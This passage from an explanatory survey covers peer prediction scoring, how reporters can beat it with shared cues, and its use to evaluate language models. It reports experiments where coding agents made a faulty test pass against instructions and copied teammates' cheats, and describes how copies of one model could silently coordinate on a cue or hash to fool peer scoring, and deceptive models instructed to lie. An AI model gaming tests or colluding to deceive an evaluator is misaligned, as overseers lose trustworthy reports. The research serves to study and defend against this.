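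This weakness matters most in small batches. With more shared essays, the evaluator compares A with the average of all the others, and exaggerating helps only if that average is unusually favourable. In the example, this happens to a marker with a fair essay 30 percent of the time when there is one other essay, but less than 1 percent of the time when there are fifty. Some distributions with three answers are also safe at any batch size. In the essay example that introduced Correlated Agreement, a marker who has seen both essays in a batch of two still cannot do better than answering honestly.

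### Scoring against a question the reporter has not seen

The marker profits because she has read the essay that the evaluator uses for comparison. Zhang and Schoenebeck remove this advantage as follows:

1. The evaluator shuffles each reporter's questions separately.
2. It picks a *joint question*, which both reporters answered, and a *disjoint question*, which only the peer answered.
3. It scores the reporter's answer to the joint question against the peer's answers to both.

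Each reporter must therefore skip at least one question that its peer answers. Since the questions are interchangeable, nothing the reporter has seen helps it predict the peer's answer to that question. With the same table of matches as before, a marker who has read a fair essay expects to earn 0.067 by saying "fair" and to lose 0.067 by saying "weak", whatever other essays she has read. After five yes signals, the test-taker expects to earn 0.18 from another yes and to lose 0.18 from a no, so she also has a reason not to break up her run of yeses.

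Honest markers still earn 0.16 on average, because the change does not affect the expected payment for any task-independent strategy. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that the same change works for every truthful rule built from bonus and penalty questions, including the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, Correlated Agreement and the variational method. Honesty is then a best reply to an honest peer even when reporters can use task-dependent strategies, a property they call *omni-truthfulness*. The result does not cover the determinant mechanism, which scores all the answers together. With AI systems, an evaluator might instead ask each question in a separate conversation, as discussed in a later section.

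The peer, however, has seen both the joint and the disjoint question. Suppose it answers only those two, without knowing which is which, and exaggerates as the marker did. An honest reporter's average payment then rises from 0.16 to 0.184. It is still an equilibrium for both to be honest, but this is no longer certain to be the best-paid pair of strategies.

### The matching-agreement score

To restore that guarantee, Zhang and Schoenebeck designed a new score for the same three answers. If the reporter's answer is i and the peer's answers to the joint and disjoint questions are j and k, the evaluator calculates

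Γ(i, j, k) = P(i, j) × P(k) − P(i, k) × P(j)

Here P(i, j) is the probability that the two reporters see i and j on the same question, and P(k) is the probability that the peer sees k on any given question. The reporter gains 1 if the result is positive, loses 1 if it is negative and gets nothing if it is zero. In effect, the evaluator uses the reporter's answer to guess which of the peer's two answers is about the same question, and rewards the reporter if the guess is right.

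Suppose the marker says "fair", and her peer calls the joint essay fair and the disjoint essay weak. The result is 0.10 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.01, so she gains 1. If the peer's two grades were swapped, she would lose 1.

The proof relies on this symmetry. Every set of signals has a mirror image in which the peer's two signals are swapped and the score for the same three answers changes sign. Together, the two cases contribute the difference between their probabilities, Γ, multiplied by a score between −1 and 1. Honest reports always give that score the right sign, so honest reporters collect the whole difference in every case. No pair of strategies can collect more, even if both are task-dependent. In the essay example, honest markers earn 0.184, the same amount the peer's exaggeration produced under the previous score.

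A reporter who ignores its signals earns zero on average. The mechanism is therefore also informed truthful against task-dependent strategies, though some lies that depend on the signals, including everyone swapping yes and no, still earn as much as honest reporting.

If the evaluator knows the sign of Γ for every combination of answers, each reporter needs to answer only two questions, one of them shared. If it has to learn the signs from the reports, the guarantee becomes approximate. With probability 1 − δ, no joint strategy earns more than ε above honesty. For C possible answers, this takes a number of questions on the order of

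C³ log(1/δ) / ε²

Moving from yes/no questions to five grades therefore multiplies the bound by about 16. The bound has the same order as the one Shnayder and colleagues proved for learned Correlated Agreement, so protecting against task-dependent strategies adds little to the bound. Reporters also gain nothing by distorting the estimates, because no other score table of this kind pays more than the correct table pays when everybody is honest.

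### When the questions are not interchangeable

Zhang and Schoenebeck still assume that signals on different questions are independent draws from one distribution, and leave correlated questions as an open problem. If a reporter's signal on one question helped predict the peer's answer to another, hiding the disjoint question from the reporter would no longer be enough.

Mandal and colleagues relax a different part of the assumption by letting each question have its own distribution. They give an example in which Correlated Agreement punishes honesty. Reporters see yes 62 percent of the time on questions 1 and 3 and 84 percent of the time on question 2. Honest reporters agree on question 1 with probability 0.56, but one reporter's answer to question 2 agrees with the other's answer to question 3 with probability 0.58, because yes is common on both. When question 1 is the bonus question, honest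 reporters therefore lose 0.02 on average.

To apply their correction, the evaluator has to know more about each type of question:

- For a type it uses as a bonus question, it must know how often each pair of answers occurs.
- For every type it might use as a penalty question, it must know how often each answer occurs.
- If answers to different questions are related, it must also know how often each pair of answers occurs across every two types it might combine. The maps platform in their study had an average of 102 questions for each kind of business in each state, which makes 5,151 pairs of types.

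The evaluator can estimate these frequencies from the reports if enough people answer each question. For m questions with n possible answers, each question needs on the order of n log(m/δ)/ε² people. If there are four times as many questions of the same type, about half as many people need to answer each one.

In the three-question example, the correction raises the average payment for honesty from −0.08 to 0.19. A reporter who always says no now earns nothing against an honest peer. But a reporter who always says yes earns 0.15 without looking at anything, so most of the payment no longer depends on effort.

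In simulations based on the platform's data, four fifths of the population answered honestly, and the rest all used the same strategy of always saying yes, always saying no or answering at random. Honesty paid more than any of these strategies for all 204 combinations of state and business type. Two rival payment rules failed at least one of these comparisons. Subjective questions tended to pay less than factual ones under the corrected mechanism, which fits the idea that people agree less about noise than about free wifi.

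Every simulated strategy treats all types of question the same way. Mandal and colleagues also assume in their proof that a reporter uses the same strategy on every question, and leave other strategies to future work. This is a serious gap, since anyone can tell a question about noise from one about wine. In the three-question example, a reporter who says no to questions 1 and 3 and yes to question 2, without looking at anything, earns 0.49 against an honest peer, more than twice what they would earn by answering honestly.

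An evaluator with several questions of each type can avoid this by drawing the penalty questions from the same type as the bonus question. The questions in each comparison are then interchangeable again, and a fixed answer for each type earns nothing. If only the peer answered the penalty question, Zhang and Schoenebeck's protection also applies within each type. But the rewards can be very small. Under Correlated Agreement, honest reporters in the example would earn about 0.03 on questions like 1 and 3 and 0.01 on questions like 2, because their signals are only weakly related once the evaluator allows for how common yes is.

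## What if the reporters coordinate?

Asking many questions at once removes the gain from some coordinated lies but not others. Two reporters who agree to say yes to everything earn nothing, and two who agree to swap every yes and no earn only what they would have earned by being honest. Both plans treat all the questions alike. Reporters can do better if they base each answer on some visible feature of the question.

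Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, pointed out that the proofs in favour of batches assume a reporter sees only one thing about each question, its signal. But a student grading an essay also sees at a glance its length, its formatting and whether it is full of grammatical errors. A *shared cue* is a feature like these that several reporters can see and coordinate on, but that is irrelevant to what the evaluator wants to know.

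### What a shared cue is worth

In the yes/no example, suppose half of the images are wide, half are tall, and shape is unrelated to violence. The two reporters agree to say yes to every wide image and no to every tall one, so neither has to judge whether an image is violent. They always match on the bonus question, but only half the time on the penalty questions, which are about two different images. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, each earns 0.50, more than two and a half times the 0.195 for honest reporting.

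Reporters who want to mislead the evaluator can use the same cue differently. They answer honestly about tall images and reverse their answers about wide ones. Since both reverse the same answers, they still match on 70 percent of the bonus questions. The reversals also even out the numbers of yes and no answers, which lowers the rate of chance matches slightly, so the reporters earn a little more than they would by being honest:

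| What the reporters do | Match on the bonus question | Match on the penalty questions | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both answer by the cue | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One answers by the cue, the other is honest | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Both reverse their answers on the half with the cue | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| One reverses on that half, the other is honest | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

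The gain from reversing is tiny here because yes and no are almost equally common, but it is much larger in a lopsided batch. In the earlier case where one image in a hundred is violent and reporters judge correctly 80 percent of the time, honest reporters earn 0.007. If they reverse half of their answers, they earn 0.18.

Shuffling the questions does not help, because the cue stays with the image. The determinant mechanism is just as vulnerable to this coordination. With four questions, it pays an average of 0.25 to reporters who follow the cue and 0.038 to honest ones.

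An imperfect cue can work too. If both reporters read the cue without error, following it beats honesty whenever between about 11 and 89 percent of the questions have it. If half the questions have it but the reporters sometimes misread it, independently of each other, following it still beats honesty as long as each reads it correctly at least about 81 percent of the time.

An evaluator would struggle to notice the reversals. Reversing half the answers leaves "yes" and "no" equally common, whereas reversing all of them would make "no" more common. An evaluator who thought to sort one reporter's answers by image shape would find 55 percent "yes" for tall images and 45 percent for wide ones, but would need about 400 questions for that gap to be twice its standard error.

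Both plans work only if enough reporters join in, which protects the evaluator. A reporter who follows the cue alone earns nothing against an honest peer. But once more than about 28 percent of the possible peers follow the cue, following it earns more than honesty. For the reversal, the threshold is just under half.

Gao and colleagues prove that this is a general weakness of payment rules that use only the reports and do not require knowing how the signals are distributed. If the cue and the real signal follow the same statistical pattern, reports based on one look just like reports based on the other, so the rule must pay the same for both. If the real signal takes effort to obtain and the cue takes none, every reporter is better off using the cue.

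### Do people find the profitable lies?

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), tested peer prediction on nearly 2,000 online workers. The players were children on Halloween who had each secretly received a sweet from the same house, either M&M's or gummy bears. A clown asked what they had got and paid them by comparing their claims. The same three or four players stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. The researchers tried four payment rules and used a statistical model to infer the players' strategies from their claims:

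| Payment rule | Average pay for joint honesty | Pay for unanimous claims | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46 percent with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Matching pays, both sweets pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36 percent with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Breaking from a unanimous claim pays more | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5 percent with three players making one claim and the fourth the other |
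| Unanimous claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2 percent with a unanimous claim |

In the second version, the payments did not favour gummy bears. But gummy bears were the slightly more common sweet, and players said afterwards that they had settled on them for that reason. So people who cannot talk can still coordinate if something makes one plan stand out.

The last two rules discouraged unanimous claims, but no game under either rule settled on everyone telling the truth. By contrast, when other workers received $0.90 a round whatever they said, two thirds of them were honest in every round.

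In that comparison, the workers on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the payment from the effect of watching other players. The researchers note that honesty took no effort in this game, and that playing repeatedly with the same partners creates strategies that a single round would not. They also tested single-question payment rules, including those of Jurca and Faltings, so the experiment does not show whether people would beat a rule that scores a batch of questions.

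In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) got a more encouraging result from a real task. Workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The right answer was 34, but some workers first read that such images contained 60 devices on average. With no bonus, this false hint raised the error in the workers' average count from 1.1 to 5.6.

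The hint worked as a shared cue, since every worker could expect the others to lean towards 60. A bonus for matching another worker's count reduced the error to 3.3, though that improvement could have been due to chance. The researchers then paid one cent for a match near 60 and six cents for a match anywhere else, and the error fell to 0.8. This payment rule is a simplified version of their *Peer Truth Serum*, which divides the reward for a match by how common the answer is expected to be.

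Faltings and colleagues objected that the Halloween experiment was a repeated game rather than a task that takes effort, and so was far from normal online work. Their own workers had no earlier rounds to learn from, so they had much less chance to coordinate. The researchers had also planted the cue themselves, so they knew what it was and could pay less for answers that followed it. They concede that their rule has an equilibrium in which everyone reports one of the least likely answers.

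The two studies are compatible. People found profitable lies when they could watch the same partners over many rounds, and they resisted a misleading cue when the evaluator knew about it and accounted for it. Neither study tests a cue that the reporters know about but the evaluator does not.

### Would plain spot checks work better?

A *spot check* compares a few answers in the batch with answers known to be correct. On a course, for example, teaching assistants could mark some of the essays themselves. An evaluator with access to spot checks can either pay by peer prediction and add occasional checks, or drop peer prediction, pay for accuracy on the checked answers and pay a flat amount for the rest.

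In their 2016 paper, Gao and colleagues prove that the first option needs more checks, even though it uses more information. Their result holds for every payment rule they examined that works without knowledge of the signal distribution, including the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule and Correlated Agreement.

In the yes/no example, suppose the effort of judging an image is equivalent to losing 0.05 in payment. On a checked answer, the evaluator applies the usual payment formula with a trusted report in place of the peer's, so honesty earns 0.195 and following the cue earns nothing. If unchecked answers earn a flat amount, honesty is worth the effort when the evaluator checks at least 26 percent of answers. If unchecked answers earn the peer score, reporters who all follow the cue get 0.50 on each one, so the evaluator must check more than 71 percent of answers before joint honesty earns them more, net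 of effort. If judging took no effort, the evaluator would still have to check more than 61 percent under peer scoring, while any number of checks would be enough under flat pay.

Peer scoring makes things worse here because it pays reporters for matching each other, and the spot checks have to outweigh that payment. Under flat pay with spot checks, a reporter's pay doesn't depend on what the others report, so honesty is each reporter's best choice whatever the others do. This is a stronger guarantee than making honesty the best-paid equilibrium. Gao and colleagues add that a peer-grading system of this kind, which two of them had helped to design, worked well in a large class over three years.

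The comparison holds peer scoring to a strict standard, since it requires honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium even when reporters have a perfect cue. An evaluator who is confident that the reporters cannot coordinate may accept honesty as an equilibrium even if it isn't the best-paid one, and this requires no checks. The result also ignores the cost of the payments. An evaluator can check fewer answers by paying more for each checked one, but checking only one in a thousand requires very large payments.

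### Passing the checks on through peers

Goel and Faltings (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, object that the number of checks grows with the number of reporters. They propose to check a few reporters directly and to judge the rest by comparison:

1. The evaluator mixes questions with known answers into the batches of a few reporters and works out how accurate each of them is.
2. It gives some of the other questions from those batches to new reporters.
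3. From how often a new reporter agrees with an old one, and the old one's known accuracy, it calculates the new reporter's accuracy.
4. It pays for that accuracy, then uses the new reporter's answers to judge others in the same way.

Suppose the correct answer is yes half the time and the first reporter is right 80 percent of the time. If the second reporter agrees with the first on 74 percent of their shared questions, and is equally accurate on yes and no questions, the second is right 90 percent of the time, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second reporter's payment is their accuracy on yes questions plus their accuracy on no questions, minus one, which is 0.8. Guessing earns zero. If the second reporter swapped every answer, they would be right 10 percent of the time and earn −0.8, so honesty and relabelling no longer earn the same.

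The first reporter doesn't have to be accurate or even honest, as long as its answers carry some information and the evaluator knows how they relate to the truth. If everyone in the first group answers by following a cue unrelated to the truth, the evaluator will see from the checks that their answers are worthless and won't use them to judge anybody. In simulations, giving five reporters 30 questions with known answers was enough to start a chain that scored 775 more.

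The calculation in step 3 assumes that reporters make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed, so it fails when they share mistakes. Suppose two reporters each judge correctly 80 percent of the time, but both reverse their answers on the 10 percent of questions that carry some cue. Each is then right 74 percent of the time. They still agree on 68 percent of the questions, which leads the evaluator to conclude wrongly that the second reporter is right 87.5 percent of the time. The evaluator pays the second reporter 0.75 instead of the 0.60 it would have earned by answering honestly. The first reporter loses by reversing its answers, because the evaluator checks it directly. But if the first reporter reverses them anyway, the second gains by doing the same on those questions.

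### Asking for the cue as well as the answer

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, look for a way to stop reporters from coordinating on the cue that doesn't require any known answers. They assume that better-informed reporters know what less-informed ones would say. Asked which American state is closest to Africa, most people say Florida. Someone who knows that the answer is Maine probably also knows that most people will say Florida. Likewise, a grader who has read an essay carefully has also noticed its grammar.

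The evaluator can therefore ask for both the superficial judgement and the considered one, and reward agreement on the considered judgement only when it exceeds what chance would produce *among questions with the same superficial judgement*. Two graders who give high marks to every essay without typing errors will agree perfectly within that group, but their marks would also match if each graded a different essay from it, so they earn nothing.

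For the images, this means drawing the bonus and penalty questions from images of the same shape. Reporters who say yes to all wide images now earn zero instead of 0.50. Reporters who reverse their answers on wide images now earn 0.195, the same as honest reporters, instead of 0.20. The correction removes the gain from reversing answers but doesn't make reversing worse than honesty, so it will not stop reporters who have some other reason to mislead the evaluator.

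In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, graders have a strong incentive to judge a cue, writing style, instead of an essay's quality. Two graders agree about style 82 percent of the time but about quality only 58 percent, so under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule they would earn four times as much by judging style. Because style and quality usually go together, a careful reading adds little to what a glance at length and style would predict. To make careful reading worthwhile for the graders who find it easiest, the evaluator must weight information about quality about 760 times as heavily as information about style.

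This remedy is suited to lazy reporters, who tend to use the most obvious cue, but determined reporters have many more to choose from. Gao and colleagues observe that reporters can make a cue out of any description of the item by *hashing* it, which means putting the text through a fixed formula that turns it into an arbitrary-looking number. Saying yes when the number is even and no when it is odd splits almost any batch roughly in half. The evaluator cannot group the questions by a cue it doesn't know about, and reporters who benefit from a secret cue have no reason to reveal it.

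### Why copies of one model need no messages

The number of possible cues makes it hard for people to coordinate. Two strangers who both thought of hashing the question would still have to settle on the same formula. Copies of one AI model have the same trained parameters, so if they receive the same instructions and questions, they will tend to reason the same way and choose the same cue without communicating.

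This weakens the usual argument for honesty as an equilibrium, which is that a reporter gains nothing by changing its strategy while the other's stays fixed. In the table above, a reporter who alone departs from honesty drops from 0.195 to zero. But if whatever leads one copy to follow the cue also leads the other to follow it, cases where only one does are very rare. The relevant comparison is then between 0.195 for joint honesty and 0.50 for the shared cue. Dasgupta and Ghosh don't worry about swapped answers because a reporter who swaps alone loses money, but that argument fails for the same reason.

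Copies can also coordinate without any intention to deceive. If two copies misread the same images in the same way, they will agree on their mistakes, which raises their peer scores. In the extreme case, two copies with no randomness in their answers match on every bonus question. If they say yes 55 percent of the time, each earns 0.495 however many of their answers are wrong, because the score then measures only how similar the reporters are.

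Copies are not always this similar in practice. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, and different earlier conversations can lead them to different answers. The evaluator can increase these differences by using models from different developers or by wording each question differently for each reporter. Rewording would destroy a cue based on hashing the text, since the two copies would get unrelated numbers, but it would not remove a cue in the content, such as whether the question is about chemistry. How far real copies would exploit such cues would have to be tested. The next section describes experiments that score language models against one another, including groups of deceptive ones.

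### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides direct evidence that one AI agent's misconduct can make another's more likely. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at passing particular tests, and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

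Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. To test whether the record caused cheating, Vaid planted cheats in it. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

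Rejecting the cheat helped, but when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every one, 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. This is perhaps because the record showed them how to cheat as well as whether cheating was allowed. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. After three rounds, 12 percent of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30 percent when honest agents stayed silent.

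These agents copied what they could see, so the experiments do not show that copies can coordinate silently through a cue. A closer result comes from an experiment in which agents worked alone and saw no cheats. When a sentence was added saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty team record without that sentence. A shared instruction can therefore push many copies towards the same misconduct without any contact between them. But more than half of the agents given the sentence still followed the rule, so copies of one model do not all act alike.

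The danger in peer scoring is that an evaluator will treat several reporters' answers as independent evidence when they have a common cause. Keeping the reporters from seeing each other's scored work removes one source of dependence, but not shared instructions or shared training.

Similar things have happened outside controlled experiments, where the causes are harder to separate. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs on a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents who looked there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case where agents used exploits that others had suggested on a message board. It cautions that agents would probably not have found the board unless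 they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have spread less cheating than it seems.

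## Do language models answer more truthfully when scored against one another?

Peer scores can expose one lying model among several, and training on those scores can make a deceptive model more accurate again. The method works less well outside maths and science, and it can favour the liars once they make up half the group. Most of the evidence comes from *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which used language models both to act as reporters and to calculate the scores.

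### Scoring an answer by what it helps another model predict

Two models that both solve a physics problem correctly will hardly ever use the same words, so an evaluator cannot simply check whether their answers match. Qiu and colleagues use a further language model, which may be much weaker than the reporters, to measure how closely two answers are related. They call it the *expert*. For each question, the method works as follows:

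1. One reporter acts as the *source* and another as the *target*.
2. The expert calculates how probable the target's exact answer is, first without the source's answer and then after reading it.
3. The source scores the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
4. The evaluator repeats this for every pair of reporters and every expert, and adds up each reporter's scores as source.

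The expert only has to assign a probability to a piece of text, which language models already do when they write, so it does not need to know the right answer. The method can also score the expert's forecasts with the logarithmic rule, but the experiments did not use this feature.

Suppose the expert knows the probabilities in the earlier yes/no example. If the source and target both say yes, the source's answer raises the probability of the target's yes from 0.55 to 0.73, so the source scores 0.28. If they disagree, it scores −0.50. Honest reporters earn 0.079 on average, which is again Shannon's mutual information.

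### What the two theorems assume

The first theorem adapts a single-question design by Schoenebeck and Yu. It assumes that all the reporters and experts share the same prior, though the evaluator doesn't need to know it. Honest answers and honest probabilities then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any reporter a higher average reward. The proof uses the data processing inequality.

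In equilibrium, the expert must also understand how the reporters are answering. If it goes on treating their answers as honest when they are not, lying together can pay more than honesty:

| What both reporters do | Expert knows how they answer | Expert assumes they are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Always say yes | 0 | 0.28 |
| Always say no | 0 | 0.39 |
| Swap yes and no | 0.079 | 0.091 |

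The experts in the experiments had fixed parameters, so they could not learn from their scores. But before forecasting with the source's answer, the expert read three earlier questions with both reporters' answers, and before forecasting without it, only the target's earlier answers. An expert that has seen the target answer yes three times can predict another yes without the source's answer, so the source has little to gain.

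Models with different training data may also have different expectations. The second theorem therefore lets priors vary, as long as those of the reporters and experts are independent draws from one population. It needs two limits. I₀ limits how strongly one reporter's answer can be tied to another's, and L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer, both on a logarithmic scale. With A possible answers, honesty is within ε of a best reply, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of reporters and the number of experts are each at least

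16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + A/δ)

Suppose a question has four options and nobody gives any of them a probability below 1 percent. For an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the formula requires about 7,500 reporters and as many experts. The experiments used a handful of each. The theorem gives a reason to expect larger and more varied groups to work better, as they did in the experiments, but it guarantees nothing about groups this small. It also shows only that honesty is close to an equilibrium, not that honesty earns the highest score.

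### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 fields, including maths, medicine, law and philosophy. They took the questions from existing tests and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. They rewrote the multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they had four copies of Llama answer questions, with one copy instructed to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring answer over the low-scoring one in each of 120,000 pairs.

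Peer training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Ranking the answers by asking a model to judge their quality directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Peer training had little effect on a Llama model that nobody had trained to deceive, so the experiment shows a model regaining accuracy it once had.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar score on models that had no reason to lie. Three small models answered each maths question in turn, and each could read the earlier answers. The score measured how much a model's answer helped that same model predict the final answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. It is not obvious why, because every model except the last trains on its own answer, and trains harder when that answer fits the final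 one badly. This should reinforce the answers that fit worst.

### A weak expert against a weak judge

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether they could use the scores to distinguish honest and deceptive versions of the same model. The reporters had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. The deceptive versions were instructed to give false but extremely convincing answers.

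A judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer scores became more reliable as the size gap widened, and they still worked when the reporters were over 100 times as large as the expert.

The researchers explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of a case alone, so a witness adds little. A weak juror depends heavily on the witness, so an honest witness helps a great deal and a misleading one does a lot of damage. Similarly, a weak expert cannot predict a strong model's answer without help, so there is a larger difference between a good source and a bad one.

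The pattern also appeared with reporters from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive reporters, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. Scoring all the questions took 20 to 80 GPU hours with two 8-billion-parameter reporters and a 7-billion-parameter expert. A judge of the same size took 10 to 30 GPU hours to rate one reporter.

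### Where the scores go wrong

How well peer scores track accuracy depends heavily on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics. It was 0.66 across all science and technology subjects and 0.33 across the rest. It was 0.02 in the humanities, where the scores were almost useless, and −0.56 for general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that peer scoring resists deception better in scientific subjects because models' expectations differ less there.

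Correlations for individual answers are much weaker. The highest for an expert was 0.19, from a model with half a billion parameters. An expert with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of −0.16, while a judge of the same size reached 0.24. The researchers attribute the low figures to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong outcome. That limits how high the correlation can be, but it cannot make it negative. In this test, an evaluator with a 7-billion-parameter model would have done better to use it as a judge.

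In another test, an honest and a deceptive version of the same model answered each question. These are the shares of questions on which the honest version scored higher, for a selection of the pairings:

| Expert | Mistral 7B reporters | Qwen 7B reporters | Qwen 3B reporters | Qwen 0.5B reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM 360M** | 72% | 79% | 80% | 71% |
| **Qwen 0.5B** | 74% | 80% | 76% | 67% |
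| **Qwen 1.5B** | 79% | 77% | 75% | 69% |
| **Qwen 3B** | 70% | 44% | 54% | 50% |
| **Qwen 7B** | 77% | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 53% | 67% | 65% | 58% |

Relative size does not explain these figures well. The expert with 3 billion parameters did worse than chance on reporters more than twice its size. The highest share in the full set of results, 81 percent, came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and reporters with 1.5 billion.

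It is also puzzling that the honest version wins at all. If an expert's probabilities are consistent with one another, each answer changes the other's log-probability by the same amount, so two reporters who are each other's only target always tie. In the yes/no example, a yes from one and a no from the other gives both −0.50. One reporter can score higher only if the expert's probabilities are inconsistent, and in most of these pairings the inconsistency happened to favour the honest version. The theorems do not predict this, so an evaluator would have to test each new expert on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

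Deterrence depends on whether a reporter would score higher by lying while everyone else's answers stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues measured this with four copies of Llama and a 360-million-parameter expert. Overall, honesty scored higher than lying, whether one, two or three of the four copies were deceptive.

For detection, the honest reporters have to outscore the deceptive ones, and the result then depends on how many are lying:

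| Deceptive reporters out of four | Expert with 7 billion parameters | Expert with 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One | Honest reporters score higher | Honest reporters score higher |
| Two | Deceptive reporters score higher | Honest reporters score higher |
| Three | Deceptive reporters score higher | Results vary |

With the larger expert, an evaluator who trusted the scores would have picked the wrong models in two of the three cases. The liars in this experiment were also at a relative disadvantage, because they were all instructed to deceive but had no plan for telling the same lie. Copies that settled on the same false answer, perhaps through a shared cue, should predict one another even better. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover only a reporter who deceives alone, and that guarantees against collusion need further research.

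### Comparing answers across questions

These experiments use many questions but do not test the batch theorems, because the algorithm scores each question separately and uses the batch only to average the scores. It uses the expert's forecast to correct for chance agreement, whereas the batch rules use the reporters' answers to other questions. The three earlier questions in the expert's instructions may improve its forecasts, but the formula does not score those questions.

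Robertson and Koyejo (2025) come closer in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both come from the same source, such as the same news article. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises, minus the share of mismatched pairs it wrongly accepts. This is essentially the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, with a language model judging the matches and the mismatched pairs serving as penalty questions.

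The researchers tested the score on ten collections of translations, summaries and peer reviews. Each had about 30 kinds of response, some faithful and others lazy or deliberately distorted. The score, computed with GPT-4o-mini, separated good-faith from bad-faith responses in all ten collections. When they asked the same model which of two responses was better, without showing it the source, its choices separated the two groups in only four.

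The score is less reliable for individual items. For translations and summaries, a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair with one bad-faith response 70 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For peer reviews, the figure was only 54 percent.

Robertson and Koyejo also tried to fool the score by changing the surface of the responses, such as by flipping capital letters. On the one collection of summaries where they report this test, accuracy fell from 77 to 71 percent at worst, but all four changes raised the average score. Two of the changes, which raised it by 0.08 and 0.11, inserted short codes made by hashing the context. Responses to the same text would carry related codes, so the codes could act as shared cues. The theoretical guarantee covers only agents that process their own signal without a shared source of randomness. The researchers did not test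 agents that deliberately add overlap to raise their scores.

### Graders paid by determinant

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant mechanism itself. One model answers multiple-choice questions, and three graders, each a model with about 7 billion parameters, mark its answers as correct or incorrect. The graders work on batches of eight tasks, and each receives the determinant payment for every pair it belongs to. Over ten rounds, each grader shifts probability towards the marks that raise its expected payment. The models' parameters don't change, and a majority vote among the graders decides the final answer.

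The percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Best rival method | Determinant payments |
|---|---|---|
| School science, easier questions | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| School science, harder questions | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| Mixed academic subjects | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| Graduate-level questions | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The last figure is still below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. On the harder school questions, the two weaker graders improved from 57 and 60 percent to 86 percent, while the strongest went from 83 to 85. All three finished within about a point of one another, so some of the gain may come from the weaker graders moving towards the strongest one's answers. The main comparison did not include graders rewarded only for agreeing with one another, so it is hard to tell how much the determinant contributed.

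Chen and colleagues prove that the graders' strategies converge to honesty, but they assume that each grader starts close to a truthful strategy and stays close to it, which excludes the reporters that worry an evaluator most. They also assume that graders make mistakes independently once the truth is fixed, because each one runs separately. But models that run separately can still make the same mistakes. Two of the three graders are built on Qwen models, and one of those is the same model that writes the answers. None of the graders was told to deceive, so the experiment shows only that cooperative models can become more accurate under these payments.

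### One model's answers scored against each other

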